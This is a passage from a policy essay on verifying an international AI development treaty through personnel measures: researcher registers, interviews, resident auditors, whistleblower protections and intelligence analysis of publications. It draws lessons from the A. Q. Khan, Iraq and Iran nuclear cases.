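Ruud Lubbers, who was Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the security service had wanted to arrest Khan in 1975. By his account, the CIA asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him, and made the same request in 1986. This is one politician's recollection 30 years later, but it is plausible because an arrest would have ended the chance to learn who Khan was buying from and working with.

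In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of attempted espionage, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because prosecutors had not served the summons properly. Pakistan enriched uranium with centrifuges based on the stolen designs and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

A watch list of leading nuclear scientists would have left out A. Q. Khan, who was a junior metallurgist at a subcontractor. He drew attention only because a colleague saw what he was doing. Once the authorities knew about him, better monitoring would not have helped unless someone was also willing to stop him.

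### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, regularly inspected Iraq's declared research centre at Tuwaitha. In November 1990 its inspectors found all the declared fuel in place. By then, thousands of Iraqis were working on an undeclared programme to enrich uranium, some of them in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Baker writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that the inspection system then concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

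Foreign intelligence services also missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme. When the American-led coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991, its target list included two nuclear sites. Inspectors later identified more than 20. The programme's scientific leader, Jafar Dhia Jafar, had trained in Britain and worked at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, so Western physicists knew him. But his public career gave little sign of what he was doing in Iraq. Few analysts were looking for calutrons, which his team mainly used to enrich uranium. The United States had used these large magnetic machines in the 1940s and then abandoned them as wasteful.

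The programme was exposed after the war, when an Iraqi defector described the calutrons to American officials and laboratories found particles of enriched uranium on the clothes of foreign hostages whom Iraq had held at its nuclear sites. In June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries carrying calutron parts away from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work the next month.

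The inspectors also wanted to know who had worked on Iraq's nuclear programme. In September 1991 Iraqi guards kept an inspection team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team would not give back documents it had found. The documents included the programme's personnel records, which inspectors could use to decide whom to question and to check any list of staff that Iraq later supplied.

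Interviews worked best when inspectors already had documents or equipment to ask about. Scientists who had denied an activity often admitted to it once they saw the evidence, and their explanations helped inspectors understand how the evidence was connected. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in 1995. Iraq then handed over a huge collection of papers and admitted that in 1990 it had begun a crash effort to make a bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel. By 1997 the IAEA considered its picture of the old programme technically coherent.

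Even so, Mahdi Obeidi, who led Iraq's centrifuge work, had buried designs and sample parts in his garden after the 1991 war. Inspectors questioned him over the years without learning of them. He told American officials about them in 2003, after Saddam had fallen.

### The dispute over interviews in 2002 and 2003

UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in November 2002 under Security Council Resolution 1441. The resolution required Iraq to name everyone who had worked on its banned programmes and to let inspectors interview them in private. Inspectors could also take scientists and their families abroad for interviews, a much stronger right than the IAEA normally has.

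Iraq's list of names was incomplete. In January 2003 Hans Blix, who led the inspectors for chemical, biological and missile work, told the Security Council that Iraq had supplied about 400 names for those programmes. Earlier inspectors had known of more than 3,500. Blix could show the gap only because his predecessors had spent years collecting names from documents and interviews.

American officials pressed Blix to use his power to take scientists abroad. They argued that nobody would speak freely within reach of Saddam's police, and Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said Saddam had ordered that any scientist who cooperated be killed along with their family. Blix replied that he would not abduct anyone or run a defection agency. A scientist who left could bring a spouse and children, but parents, siblings and cousins would stay behind. Leaving would be just as risky for a scientist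 who had nothing to reveal.

By 7 March 2003, Blix's inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews and ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. Blix said he would soon ask for interviews abroad, but none took place before the United States and its allies invaded on 20 March.

The refusals were poor evidence of guilt, because a frightened scientist would refuse whether or not there was a weapons programme. Some scientists asked for a tape recorder or an official witness, which might have been a way to obstruct the interview or to prove later that they had betrayed nothing.

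American intelligence agencies had already misinterpreted what the scientists were doing. Their joint estimate of October 2002 was that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The main evidence was a purchase of aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges. The estimate also cited Iraq's efforts to re-establish its "cadre of weapons personnel". President Bush mentioned Saddam's meetings with nuclear scientists in a speech that month. When a Senate committee reviewed the intelligence in 2004, it found reports of such meetings but no reports that the scientists were doing weapons work.

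Defectors made matters worse. An Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, invented an account of mobile biological weapons laboratories that became central to the American case for war. Hussein Kamel had told UN interviewers in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. American leaders cited his defection as proof that Iraq hid things, but left out this statement.

The inspectors' site visits gave a more accurate picture. On 7 March 2003, the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that three months of inspections had found no plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent after the invasion, had free access to sites, papers and captured officials. It concluded in 2004 that the programme had ended in 1991.

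The Survey Group also found that Saddam's government had stopped nuclear scientists from leaving their jobs or the country, and had raised their pay. American analysts were therefore right that Iraq was trying to keep its experts, but they wrongly assumed that the experts were building something. The government seems to have been preserving the option of starting again. A state that had signed an AI treaty might keep its researchers together for the same reason.

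### Iran's refusal

Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a physicist and officer in Iran's Revolutionary Guards, had led a research centre that the IAEA suspected of nuclear weapons work. The agency asked to interview him, but Iran refused. The UN Security Council noted the refusal when it added him to its sanctions list in March 2007.

The IAEA never got to interview Fakhrizadeh, so it relied on documents, purchase records, interviews with other people and intelligence from member states. In December 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb until the end of 2003, and that some of the work had continued until 2009. Fakhrizadeh could have explained much that the documents left unclear, if he had told the truth.

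Iran's refusal drew attention to him but did not show what he was doing. From 2010, when assassins began killing Iranian nuclear scientists, Iran had a reason other than concealment to keep him away from foreigners. It could still present other officials and say it was cooperating. An inspected state can do this whenever a treaty lets it choose who speaks for a programme.

### Where the useful clues came from

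Most of the valuable early warnings came from people close to the work. Veerman saw Khan's behaviour firsthand, and the Iraqi defector knew about the calutrons. The Soviet Union had the Maud Report because someone in the British government passed it on. Flerov is the main example of an outsider who detected a secret project by watching a profession from a distance, and he knew the field well enough to notice which papers were missing. A treaty might therefore gain more from making it safe for colleagues to report what they see than from monitoring more people.

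Outside monitoring was better at helping investigators decide where to look. Calvert's addresses helped the Alsos teams find the scientists, and repeated mentions of the small town of Hechingen led them to suspect a laboratory there. In Germany and Iraq, the investigators then relied on what they found on site.

The worst errors began with accurate observations. German physicists were publishing on isotope separation, and Saddam was meeting nuclear scientists, but in both cases analysts already believed in a secret programme and fitted the facts to that belief. Peierls avoided this by asking what the universities would look like if Germany had mobilised its physicists. Before it suspects anyone, a verifying state could similarly record how often AI researchers normally change jobs, stop publishing or move to government work.

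### Why AI would be harder

Nuclear inspectors have a material to trace. Baker explains that the IAEA concentrates on uranium and plutonium because obtaining them in weapon-usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb, and because they are rare and give off radiation. AI has no equivalent material, though chips come closest. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, inspectors could verify large-scale training on chips about as well as they verify nuclear agreements. This argument covers training runs on thousands of specialised chips but leaves out research that uses only a few chips.

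Nuclear material also leaves traces. Uranium particles on a hostage's clothes can reveal work done months earlier. A chip that has finished a banned training run looks the same as one that has not, unless someone designed it to keep a record. This makes it harder both to catch a cheat and to clear an innocent state. ElBaradei's inspectors could visit the suspect Iraqi buildings and report that they had found no sign of enrichment. AI inspectors who heard that 50 researchers were meeting in secret might have nothing comparable to test.

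In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. Many of these tools depend on measuring nuclear material, but some do not, such as the agency's database of news reports, scientific articles and social media posts. Software updates it twice a day, and analysts then check it by hand. Krawec thinks independent researchers could soon build a similar database for AI without permission from any state or company. It would do what Calvert's staff did with newspapers and journals, but faster.

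Tracking people with such a database would be harder than it was for Calvert or Peierls, because AI is a large civilian industry. Most German physicists in the 1940s had university posts and public teaching duties, so an absence stood out. Many frontier AI specialists work for companies that already keep their methods secret for commercial reasons, so it would not be unusual for them to publish nothing. Iraq had no civilian explanation for a lorry full of calutron parts, but a covert AI project could operate behind a legal company that hires the same people and buys the same equipment.

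AI researchers can also work remotely. Jafar's engineers had to go where the calutrons were, but an AI researcher can run an experiment from home on chips in another country. A home address, which was worth months of effort to Calvert, would reveal very little. A government running a large secret project might still prefer to gather its researchers at a closed site, as the United States did at Los Alamos and the Soviet Union did at Sarov, because rivals can intercept remote connections and staff at home are harder to supervise. A few people testing ideas on a small cluster would have less reason to work at one site.

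## Registers, interviews, resident auditors and whistleblowers

A state that consents to monitoring can give inspectors a list of its specialists, permission to question them and desks inside their laboratories, all of which intelligence services struggle to get. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, Article IX covers most of these measures and Article X adds protection for whistleblowers. But consent also gives the inspected state some control over who is listed and who comes to the interviews, and critics think a determined state could use that control to defeat the whole approach.

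### What Article IX asks of states

Each state must create an agency, or empower an existing one, to keep in touch with researchers and organisations whose work comes close to restricted research. The agency tells them what the limits are and penalises those who cross them. If existing penalties are too weak to deter violations, the state must pass stronger laws.

The agency also deals with accidental discoveries, as someone improving a weather model might find a much cheaper way to train any AI model. They would report it through a secure system instead of publishing it, and the agency would share the report with the treaty's Research Controls division, which decides what counts as restricted research. Scher and colleagues compare the agency to the US Department of Energy and its National Nuclear Security Administration, which keep in contact with people whose work could produce nuclear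 secrets.

The international checks are less definite. The Research Controls division would design them, and the draft suggests but does not require interviews, employment tracking and resident auditors.

American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews. They could question people who used to do restricted research or who now work close to it, and the researcher's home state could have someone present to prevent misconduct. For example, an engineer at OpenAI might have to answer questions from Chinese officials, and an engineer in Paris might answer questions from American and Chinese officials while a French official watched.

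This would be an unusual arrangement for a treaty that aims at worldwide membership. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties. Bilateral treaties used the two states' own inspectors 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution about 47% of the time. An institution's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a possible compromise, in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to do the interviewing.

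The number of interviews looks manageable. If each interviewer held two a day for 200 days a year, 25 interviewers could see 5,000 researchers twice a year, and 250 could see 50,000 that often. The organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has about 100 inspectors, so two great powers could employ even 250 interviewers.

Tracking employment would cover the same people as the interviews. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center as their precedent. It was set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs, and it both tracked scientists and offered them work. An AI treaty might have to do the same, since it would put many researchers out of a job.

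The auditors would come from the United States and China and work full-time inside selected organisations, including former AI laboratories and projects whose permitted work is hard to distinguish from restricted research. Scher points to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

Rival states have also accepted each other's resident inspectors. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every lorry that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors could weigh and scan the lorries but could not enter the factory. A research laboratory ships no comparable goods that could be checked at the gate, so its auditors would have to work inside, reading code and attending meetings, which is a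 much larger concession.

Resident auditors would need enough expertise to recognise a new training method, which could make them expensive to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. A halt to frontier AI development would probably narrow this gap, because companies could no longer pay people to build better models.

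### Signatures, monitored laptops and lie detectors

Scher's later catalogue lists 28 measures for checking compliance with restrictions on research, divided into four groups. He ranks the measures within each group by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks. Most of the measures that concern people are in two of the groups, one for finding covert projects and one for supervising declared organisations.

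Signed attestations are among the cheapest measures. At regular intervals, at least five employees from different parts of an organisation would sign a statement that the organisation had no restricted research under way or planned. The model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, under which the heads of American companies must certify their financial reports each quarter and face criminal penalties if they lie. Scher expects attestations to fail against a highly competent adversary. They would work better against a company whose managers wanted to cheat without their government's knowledge, because the managers would have to deceive the signatories or persuade them to risk prison.

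Inspectors could also oversee monitoring software on researchers' work devices. Many employers already use such software to stop confidential data from leaving, but without supervision by foreign officials. Automated analysis could keep most of the data private by passing on only what looked suspicious. But the software would miss anything a researcher did on a personal laptop. Scher therefore lists secure workplaces without personal devices, and the checks of network activity and door badges that companies use to catch employees with a secret second job. He ranks these last of the 12 measures for declared organisations, and ranks automated review of the organisation's code first, ahead of auditors and monitoring software.

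The evidence for lie detection is poor. The CIA and the National Security Agency make all their staff take polygraph tests, but Scher, citing a 2003 review by the US National Research Council, writes that scientists have not established the polygraph as a reliable screening tool. He would still fund research into better methods, and thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation.

A lie-detection test could flag far more innocent people than guilty ones. Suppose 20 of 5,000 registered researchers belong to a covert project, and the test catches 80% of liars but wrongly flags 10% of honest people. It would flag 16 members of the project and 498 innocent people. Only about one in 32 of those flagged would be guilty, and inspectors would need some other way to identify them.

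In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and his co-authors agree that reliable lie detection would make interviews much stronger, but they decline to recommend developing it because governments could abuse it. No such technology exists yet, so a treaty signed soon would have to do without it regardless.

### One researcher, from registration to interview

Zhao Min, a hypothetical researcher, has worked on pretraining at a Chinese AI company for four years when the treaty takes effect. The company declares itself to the inspectors as a high-risk organisation and stops developing new models. China's new agency enters Zhao's name, employer and past projects in a register. An official tells her which work is now illegal and how to report violations, and the company installs monitoring software on her work laptop.

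Ten months later, bored with maintenance, she leaves for a small firm that writes software for reading medical scans. The treaty permits work on medical diagnosis, so the move is legal. Her old employer reports it and the agency updates the register. The inspectors then look into whether the firm has customers, how many chips it has declared and why it needs a pretraining specialist. They also notice that six of her former colleagues have joined it, and they ask to interview her.

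Two American officials question Zhao while a Chinese official listens. She describes her project, her manager and the size of her training runs. The Americans compare her answers with the firm's declaration and with what her colleagues told them separately.

How much the Americans learn depends on who, if anyone, is cheating. If the firm is honest, the accounts match and they leave slightly more confident that it is. If Zhao and two friends are testing forbidden algorithms at night on eight chips, her government has no reason to protect her. The official in the room wants the same answers as the Americans, and the government can search her flat and bank records.

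If the firm is a front for a covert state project, the official may already know the answers. Zhao and her colleagues will have rehearsed their answers, and she will know what could happen to her if she departs from them. The Americans might hear much the same story as they would from an honest firm. Alternatively, the government might say she has moved to a military institute where her work is secret. That might be true, so her absence would be suspicious but poor evidence of guilt, like the Iraqi scientists' refusals to be interviewed.

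### Existing rights to interview people

Inspectors already have some right to ask questions. Scher notes that the Verification Annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly lets them interview facility staff. The main precedent in nuclear inspections is the Model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997. According to Scher and colleagues, it lets inspectors look for undeclared nuclear material at sites in states that have accepted it, and interview operators during these visits.

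These rights let inspectors question people who work at the plants they visit. Article IX would let inspectors follow a person from one employer to the next, so they could question Zhao about her old job even if they had no reason to visit her new firm. The UN's 2002 demand for interviews with Iraqi weapons scientists came closer to this, but the Security Council imposed it on Iraq, whereas the United States and China would have to accept Article IX voluntarily.

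Inspectors in Iraq did best when they had documents to ask about. To get such documents, Scher suggests letting an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, issue warrants to search the homes, files and computers of suspected researchers. Research is difficult to do without notes and experiment logs, so a search might find some. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows one member to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another, which the other has no right to refuse, though no member has ever used this power.

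### How a whistleblower could report safely

An interviewer has to choose the right person and ask the right question. A whistleblower from inside a covert project solves both problems, and Scher puts whistleblowers at the top of his measures for finding such projects.

Article X of the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would protect anyone who reports a violation in good faith, including employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials, as well as family members and close associates who help them or are endangered by the report. Whistleblowers could report to the treaty's own technical body or directly to a member state, so a Chinese engineer could legally report to the United States. Confidentiality agreements would not bind them. Members would have to prevent all retaliation, from dismissal to imprisonment and violence, and mistreating a whistleblower would itself breach the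 treaty. Scher and colleagues added these terms because nuclear inspections have nothing similar, so an informant depends on the laws of the state they are informing on.

Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, with travel documents and safe transit. The United States has done this for people with sensitive knowledge. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. As in Iraq, though, other relatives would remain within the government's reach.

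The whistleblower first has to get a message out. Baker and his co-authors point out that encryption and anonymous browsing protect a message in transit, but not someone whose screen is on camera or whose computer the state has tampered with. They propose that the inspected state regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifying state has secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long conversation would not give a whistleblower away.

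During an inspection visit, an employee could read the declarations that concerned their own work and say whether they were true. The employee could expose a false declaration this way without knowing about any treaty violation. For example, a technician might read that a cluster had spent March training a medical model and remember that it was running something else. The two sides would agree in advance on what the inspectors could ask and how much the employee could reveal, to keep the visits from becoming a way to steal code.

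The inspected state might leave people off the list of relevant employees or send impostors. Inspectors could compare the list with publications and social media, test whether interviewees had the knowledge their jobs required, and check whether the size of each team looked normal. Each impostor would also add another person who could reveal the deception. At companies as large as the chipmaker TSMC or Amazon's cloud business, which have around 100,000 employees each, inspectors could not interview everyone and would have to choose whom to see.

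Two clauses of Article X in the MIRI draft conflict over how to handle whistleblowers' reports. One requires the technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary. The other requires it to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If a whistleblower came from a secret Chinese team of 50, the details of the report might let China identify them. Unless the treaty exempts these reports from the sharing requirement, whistleblowers would be safer going directly to the other government.

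The other weakness is that inspectors might be unable to act on the information. They could demand access to a suspect site within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's Executive Council had agreed by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block a search of its own territory. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, because states rarely invoke challenge inspections against a country backed by a great power. A treaty could also let whistleblower reports trigger inspections automatically, for example once several people had independently described the same site.

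### Paying for information

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in penalties as a result of their information. Scher reports that the programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, and considers it a direct model for rewarding people who reveal covert AI projects.

The SEC's model would need changes because it pays rewards out of penalties, and exposing a secret government laboratory might produce no fine. States would have to set up a fund and agree on what a discovery was worth. Rewards also tempt people to invent accusations. Baker and his co-authors suggest paying only when investigators can confirm the claim independently, which again depends on getting into the site.

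Scher and colleagues left rewards for whistleblowers out of the treaty text and mention them only as an option, because governments might see them as paying citizens to betray their country. This objection is strongest in the most important cases, where the violator is the government itself. A government might not mind a foreign power rewarding someone for exposing a rogue company, but it would resent an offer of $20 million to its own weapons scientists. Each state could instead promise rewards to people who report violations at home, though this would probably achieve little if the state itself were cheating.

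### Loyal staff and missing witnesses

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claim. Harack and colleagues at Oxford reached a much less favourable conclusion in 2025. Scher is one of the many contributors to their report, which states that its authors do not all agree with every claim.

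Harack and colleagues first describe a whistleblower scheme close to the ideal. It would cover a group of people who were certain to know whether the state was complying. Each would regularly travel alone to a secure building in a neutral place and give a single yes-or-no answer. Nobody would see the answers until they were pooled, so no one could trace an answer to a person.

They argue that a state could still defeat it by keeping the forbidden work away from everyone in the group, filling the group with people it trusted, or threatening its members. The threats would not have to be realistic. A scientist might stay silent because they believed the state could identify them or would punish the whole group if anyone talked.

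The same methods work against interviews. An agreement can require people to tell the truth, but that gives the interviewer no reason to believe them. The state decides who learns about a violation, so it can choose people for their loyalty or make them unavailable for interviews. It could also hand over extensive files on how it recruits, supervises and restricts its researchers, but leave out the loyalty tests and threats it uses.

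Their most basic objection is the asymmetric burden of proof, which even constant surveillance would not remove. If AI systems watched all 5,000 people on a register day and night, the inspectors would still have to show that nobody else could do the work. Most of DeepSeek's staff trained in China, which suggests how hard this would be to show in a country with strong universities. The surveillance system would also hold so many secrets that every intelligence service would try to break into it.

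Harack and colleagues conclude that whistleblower schemes can help in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not with militaries or secret government projects.

### Access that reassures also exposes secrets

Even an honest state might refuse monitoring that could expose its weaknesses. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies to AI an argument that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman made to explain why arms control is rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activities to trust that the rival is complying, but this access can also reveal weaknesses that the monitoring state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst when a state cannot learn enough from outside and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side, such as a former AI laboratory that still serves its old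 models.

Personnel monitoring exposes secrets, whether through registers, interviews or audits. A rival could use a register of the best AI researchers, with their employers and specialities, to choose whom to recruit, hack or blackmail. If 30 reinforcement learning specialists moved to one naval institute, the register would reveal a military priority even if the work was legal. An interviewer who asks what someone does all day will also learn about work unrelated to compliance, and an auditor who reads code for signs of new algorithms will also see the existing ones.

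Daley proposes making the evidence of compliance separable from other information, and letting the inspected state check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He calls this filterability and is unsure whether it can work against a state. It suits automated code review and the pooled yes-or-no answers in the ideal whistleblower scheme much better than it suits interviews or resident auditors.

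He also warns of a vicious circle. A state that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state then demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of espionage. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Negotiators might drop interviews from an AI treaty in the same way.

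### Six layers instead of one

Baker and his co-authors concede that it is unclear how well personnel measures would work. A violator could use a small group of carefully vetted people and keep them under surveillance. But they argue that these measures do not have to work alone, and they propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on hardware: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence.

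In principle, a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance, so a cheat would have to get past all six. The layers also strengthen each other. To defeat the hardware checks, a state would need people to find flaws in chips, tamper with them or alter their designs, and any of these people could reveal the cheating. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told the researchers that changing a design normally requires several approvals, so many employees would know about it. A hardware security academic estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 researchers in that field, which might be few enough for inspectors to offer the leading ones a safe way to report.

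The personnel layers are available sooner than the hardware layers. Governments already know how to run interviews and whistleblower programmes, but it will probably be possible to circumvent the hardware layers until engineers solve several difficult problems. If leaders wanted an agreement within months, they would have to rely heavily on the personnel layers at first.

However, the proposal has a narrower purpose than the MIRI draft, as it deals with projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Such projects involve many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors on GPT-4, and a hidden data centre would add builders, guards, suppliers and accountants. Restricted research on a few chips might involve only five people.

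### Who is right about what

Supporters of personnel monitoring have the better case for declared companies and universities. These organisations employ many people who never agreed to break the law and whose government has no motive to silence them. Attestations, auditors and a safe way to report violations would make it hard for a manager to hide a banned project for long. Harack and colleagues partly agree, accepting that whistleblower schemes can work in open settings.

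The six-layer proposal also answers them fairly well on large covert projects. A state can choose 30 loyal researchers, but it is harder to be sure that every electrician and accountant is loyal. It can still compartmentalise the work, as the Manhattan Project did, so that most of these people don't understand what they are helping to build. The routine visits are a good response to that, because an employee can contradict a false declaration without knowing what the project is for.

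The three personnel layers (whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence) are not fully independent. The loyalty or fear that keeps a scientist from reporting a violation will also help them lie in an interview and reject a foreign spy's approach. National intelligence is less exposed to this problem because intercepting messages doesn't depend on anyone's loyalty. But a state that had secured its scientists' loyalty would have weakened all three layers at once, so inspectors would be wrong to treat three clean results as three independent pieces of evidence.

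Both sides are partly right about secrecy. Harack and colleagues think states would never agree to a robust interview programme when the stakes are high. Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to a narrow set of agreed questions, which might make them acceptable, as careful rules did for inspectors at missile plants. But a suspicious interviewer learns most from unexpected follow-up questions, which the agreement would forbid. Such interviews would probably catch careless liars but miss well-prepared ones.

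Harack and colleagues are right about undeclared teams, but the chip monitoring they prefer would also miss small-scale research. If a state ran a small, loyal, undeclared team, inspectors would have nobody to interview and no laboratory to put an auditor in. Only someone who knew about the team could reveal it through the treaty's procedures, and the state would have kept the team small to limit how many people knew.

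## How intelligence services could find a hidden team

An intelligence service can look for an undeclared team without asking the inspected state for names or interviews. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of security devices for AI chips, says agencies might watch a rival's AI researchers for changes in behaviour that suggest secret work. It is unclear how well this would work, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the detection of secret AI projects among the questions that still need research. Most published methods come from the search for nuclear weapons programmes.

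### From a watch list to a lead

Analysts would begin with the people a covert project would most like to hire. They could take names from model credits, conference papers and patents, then record each person's speciality, employer and closest collaborators. Scher distinguishes monitoring known specialists from searching for people nobody suspects yet.

The analysts would then record what is normal for each person. Suppose one researcher publishes four papers a year on average, at random intervals. The chance of a year without a paper is about 2%, so a gap that long is worth a closer look. For a colleague who averages one paper a year, the chance is 37%, so the same gap means very little.

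One person's silence can have many causes, so analysts would look for groups of people who go quiet at about the same time. Because a frontier project needs a mixture of skills, it would be more suspicious if a cluster engineer, a pretraining specialist and two experts in reinforcement learning all dropped out of sight within a few months, especially if they had worked together before. Each extra person makes coincidence less likely, unless a single innocent cause could explain all the silences. For example, a company that forbids its staff to publish could silence 50 people in the same month.

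At this point the analysts have a lead, such as six names, a rough date and perhaps a city. They would send it to collectors, the officers who run satellites, intercepts and informants, with specific questions, such as whether a building in that city has started to use far more electricity and who pays the six people now. Collectors can watch six people closely, which they couldn't do with 5,000. Showing that the six were breaking the treaty would require evidence about the work itself, such as a message about a training run or an account from someone on the staff.

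A hidden team would be hardest to find just after a treaty took effect. If frontier research fell to a tenth of its earlier level or less, as Scher guesses, thousands of specialists would change jobs or projects within months. Their old habits would no longer show what was normal for them, so people joining a covert project would look much like everyone else. A government would need records from before the treaty to know whom to follow, and new records once researchers had settled into permitted work.

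### What scientific papers reveal

The IAEA already reads scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and set up a centre for open-source information in 1997. Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki (2009), in *Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration in the IAEA*, describe a system that filtered thousands of items, of which analysts reviewed hundreds every day. The agency compiled more than 100 files on states each year and compared them with the states' declarations, inspectors' reports, satellite images and environmental samples. Krawec reports that each analyst looks after a set of countries and spends between five minutes and an hour a day keeping the database in order.

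The scientific literature is most useful when inspectors have nothing to measure. States that have accepted the Additional Protocol must declare some research on the nuclear fuel cycle even if it involves no nuclear material. Barletta and colleagues write that the International Atomic Energy Agency depends largely on open sources to check these declarations. AI research on a few chips is hard to inspect for the same reason.

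IAEA staff later tried using software to find connections in the literature. El Gebaly, Schuler and colleagues (2014), in *Technical Publications As Indicators For Nuclear Fuel Cycle Declarable Activities*, tested a program from the American company Palantir on records from three databases of scientific literature and on patents from around the world. They wanted to map which scientists and institutions were working together, so that analysts could compare the map with what states had declared. Patents can give an earlier signal than papers because inventors often file before they publish. But patent offices usually keep applications confidential for 18 months, which is a long time in AI.

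The software extracted authors, titles and affiliations, and analysts then discarded irrelevant material and studied the remaining clusters, as Schuler explained at a meeting covered in *IAEA, PNNL Discuss Analytical Models for Nonproliferation* (Tabirian, 2015).

In a co-authorship network, each scientist is a point and each shared paper is a line between two points. A scientist with many lines, or one who links otherwise separate groups, is probably important to the field. Kas, Khadka and colleagues (2012), in *Analyzing scientific networks for nuclear capabilities assessment*, proposed using scientific networks to describe the capabilities and relative positions of countries involved in research relevant to nuclear weapons, and the links between those countries. Comparing countries this way could help a government decide which ones to study, but it could not show whether particular scientists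 had joined a secret team.

A network drawn at one moment also doesn't show change, so *Dynamic Network Analysis of Nuclear Science Literature for Research Influence Assessment* (2023) puts more emphasis on how influence spreads through collaborations over time. That is closer to what analysts need for a watch list, since they want to know who has moved.

In *Early Inference of Nuclear Technology-Directed Research Activities of Authors from Scientific Publications*, Thomas, Weems and colleagues (2024) at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States tried to infer what individual scientists were working towards. They treated each scientist's papers as a series of choices and calculated which goal would best explain them. Each new paper changes how probable each goal is. For example, enrichment would become a more likely goal as a chemist moved from general work on fluorine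 to the corrosion caused by uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment plants.

They tested this on 29,196 publication records about a civil nuclear technology and presented the result as a proof of concept. A covert programme would withhold its most revealing papers, which scientists working on a civil technology have little reason to do. The method might therefore be most useful before a project becomes secret, while its future members are still publishing.

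Published papers can also mislead analysts. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation* warns that deliberate falsehoods can compromise open-source analysis, including analysis of scientific literature. If a state kept publishing under the names of researchers who had moved to secret work, a system that counted papers would still record them as active in open research.

### When silence is normal

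These methods suit a field in which most scientists publish, as nuclear physicists did before Georgy Flerov noticed that their papers had stopped appearing. But at the leading AI companies, it is already normal for researchers not to publish.

Model credits fill part of this gap, since they include engineers who never write papers. But companies publish credits only when they release a model, and a treaty that stopped new frontier models would also stop new credits. Publications and credits would therefore help a government draw up its watch list and learn who had worked with whom, but they would be much less useful for noticing that someone on the list had disappeared.

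Frequent job changes would also complicate the search. If 15% of 5,000 specialists changed employer each year, analysts would have 750 moves to examine, or about 14 a week. After each move, they would have to work out what was now normal for that person, because the new employer might have different rules on publishing. Even a group that moves together may be innocent, like the start-up team that followed David Luan to Amazon, but a covert project could produce the same pattern by recruiting an experienced team.

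Under a treaty, a lack of publications might eventually become more informative, because specialists who moved into university research or medicine would have more reason to publish than they had at OpenAI or DeepSeek. However, some would take secret but permitted jobs in defence, which outsiders would find hard to distinguish from work on a covert project.

Krawec proposes a public AI database that would gather conference proceedings, research collaborations, patent filings, social media posts and shipping records for computing hardware, labelled by country, company and model. Krawec accepts that its coverage would be incomplete. It would work best against people who were not hiding. Scher thinks some researchers might break a treaty openly, for instance by publishing forbidden results because they opposed the restrictions.

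### Jobs, travel and money

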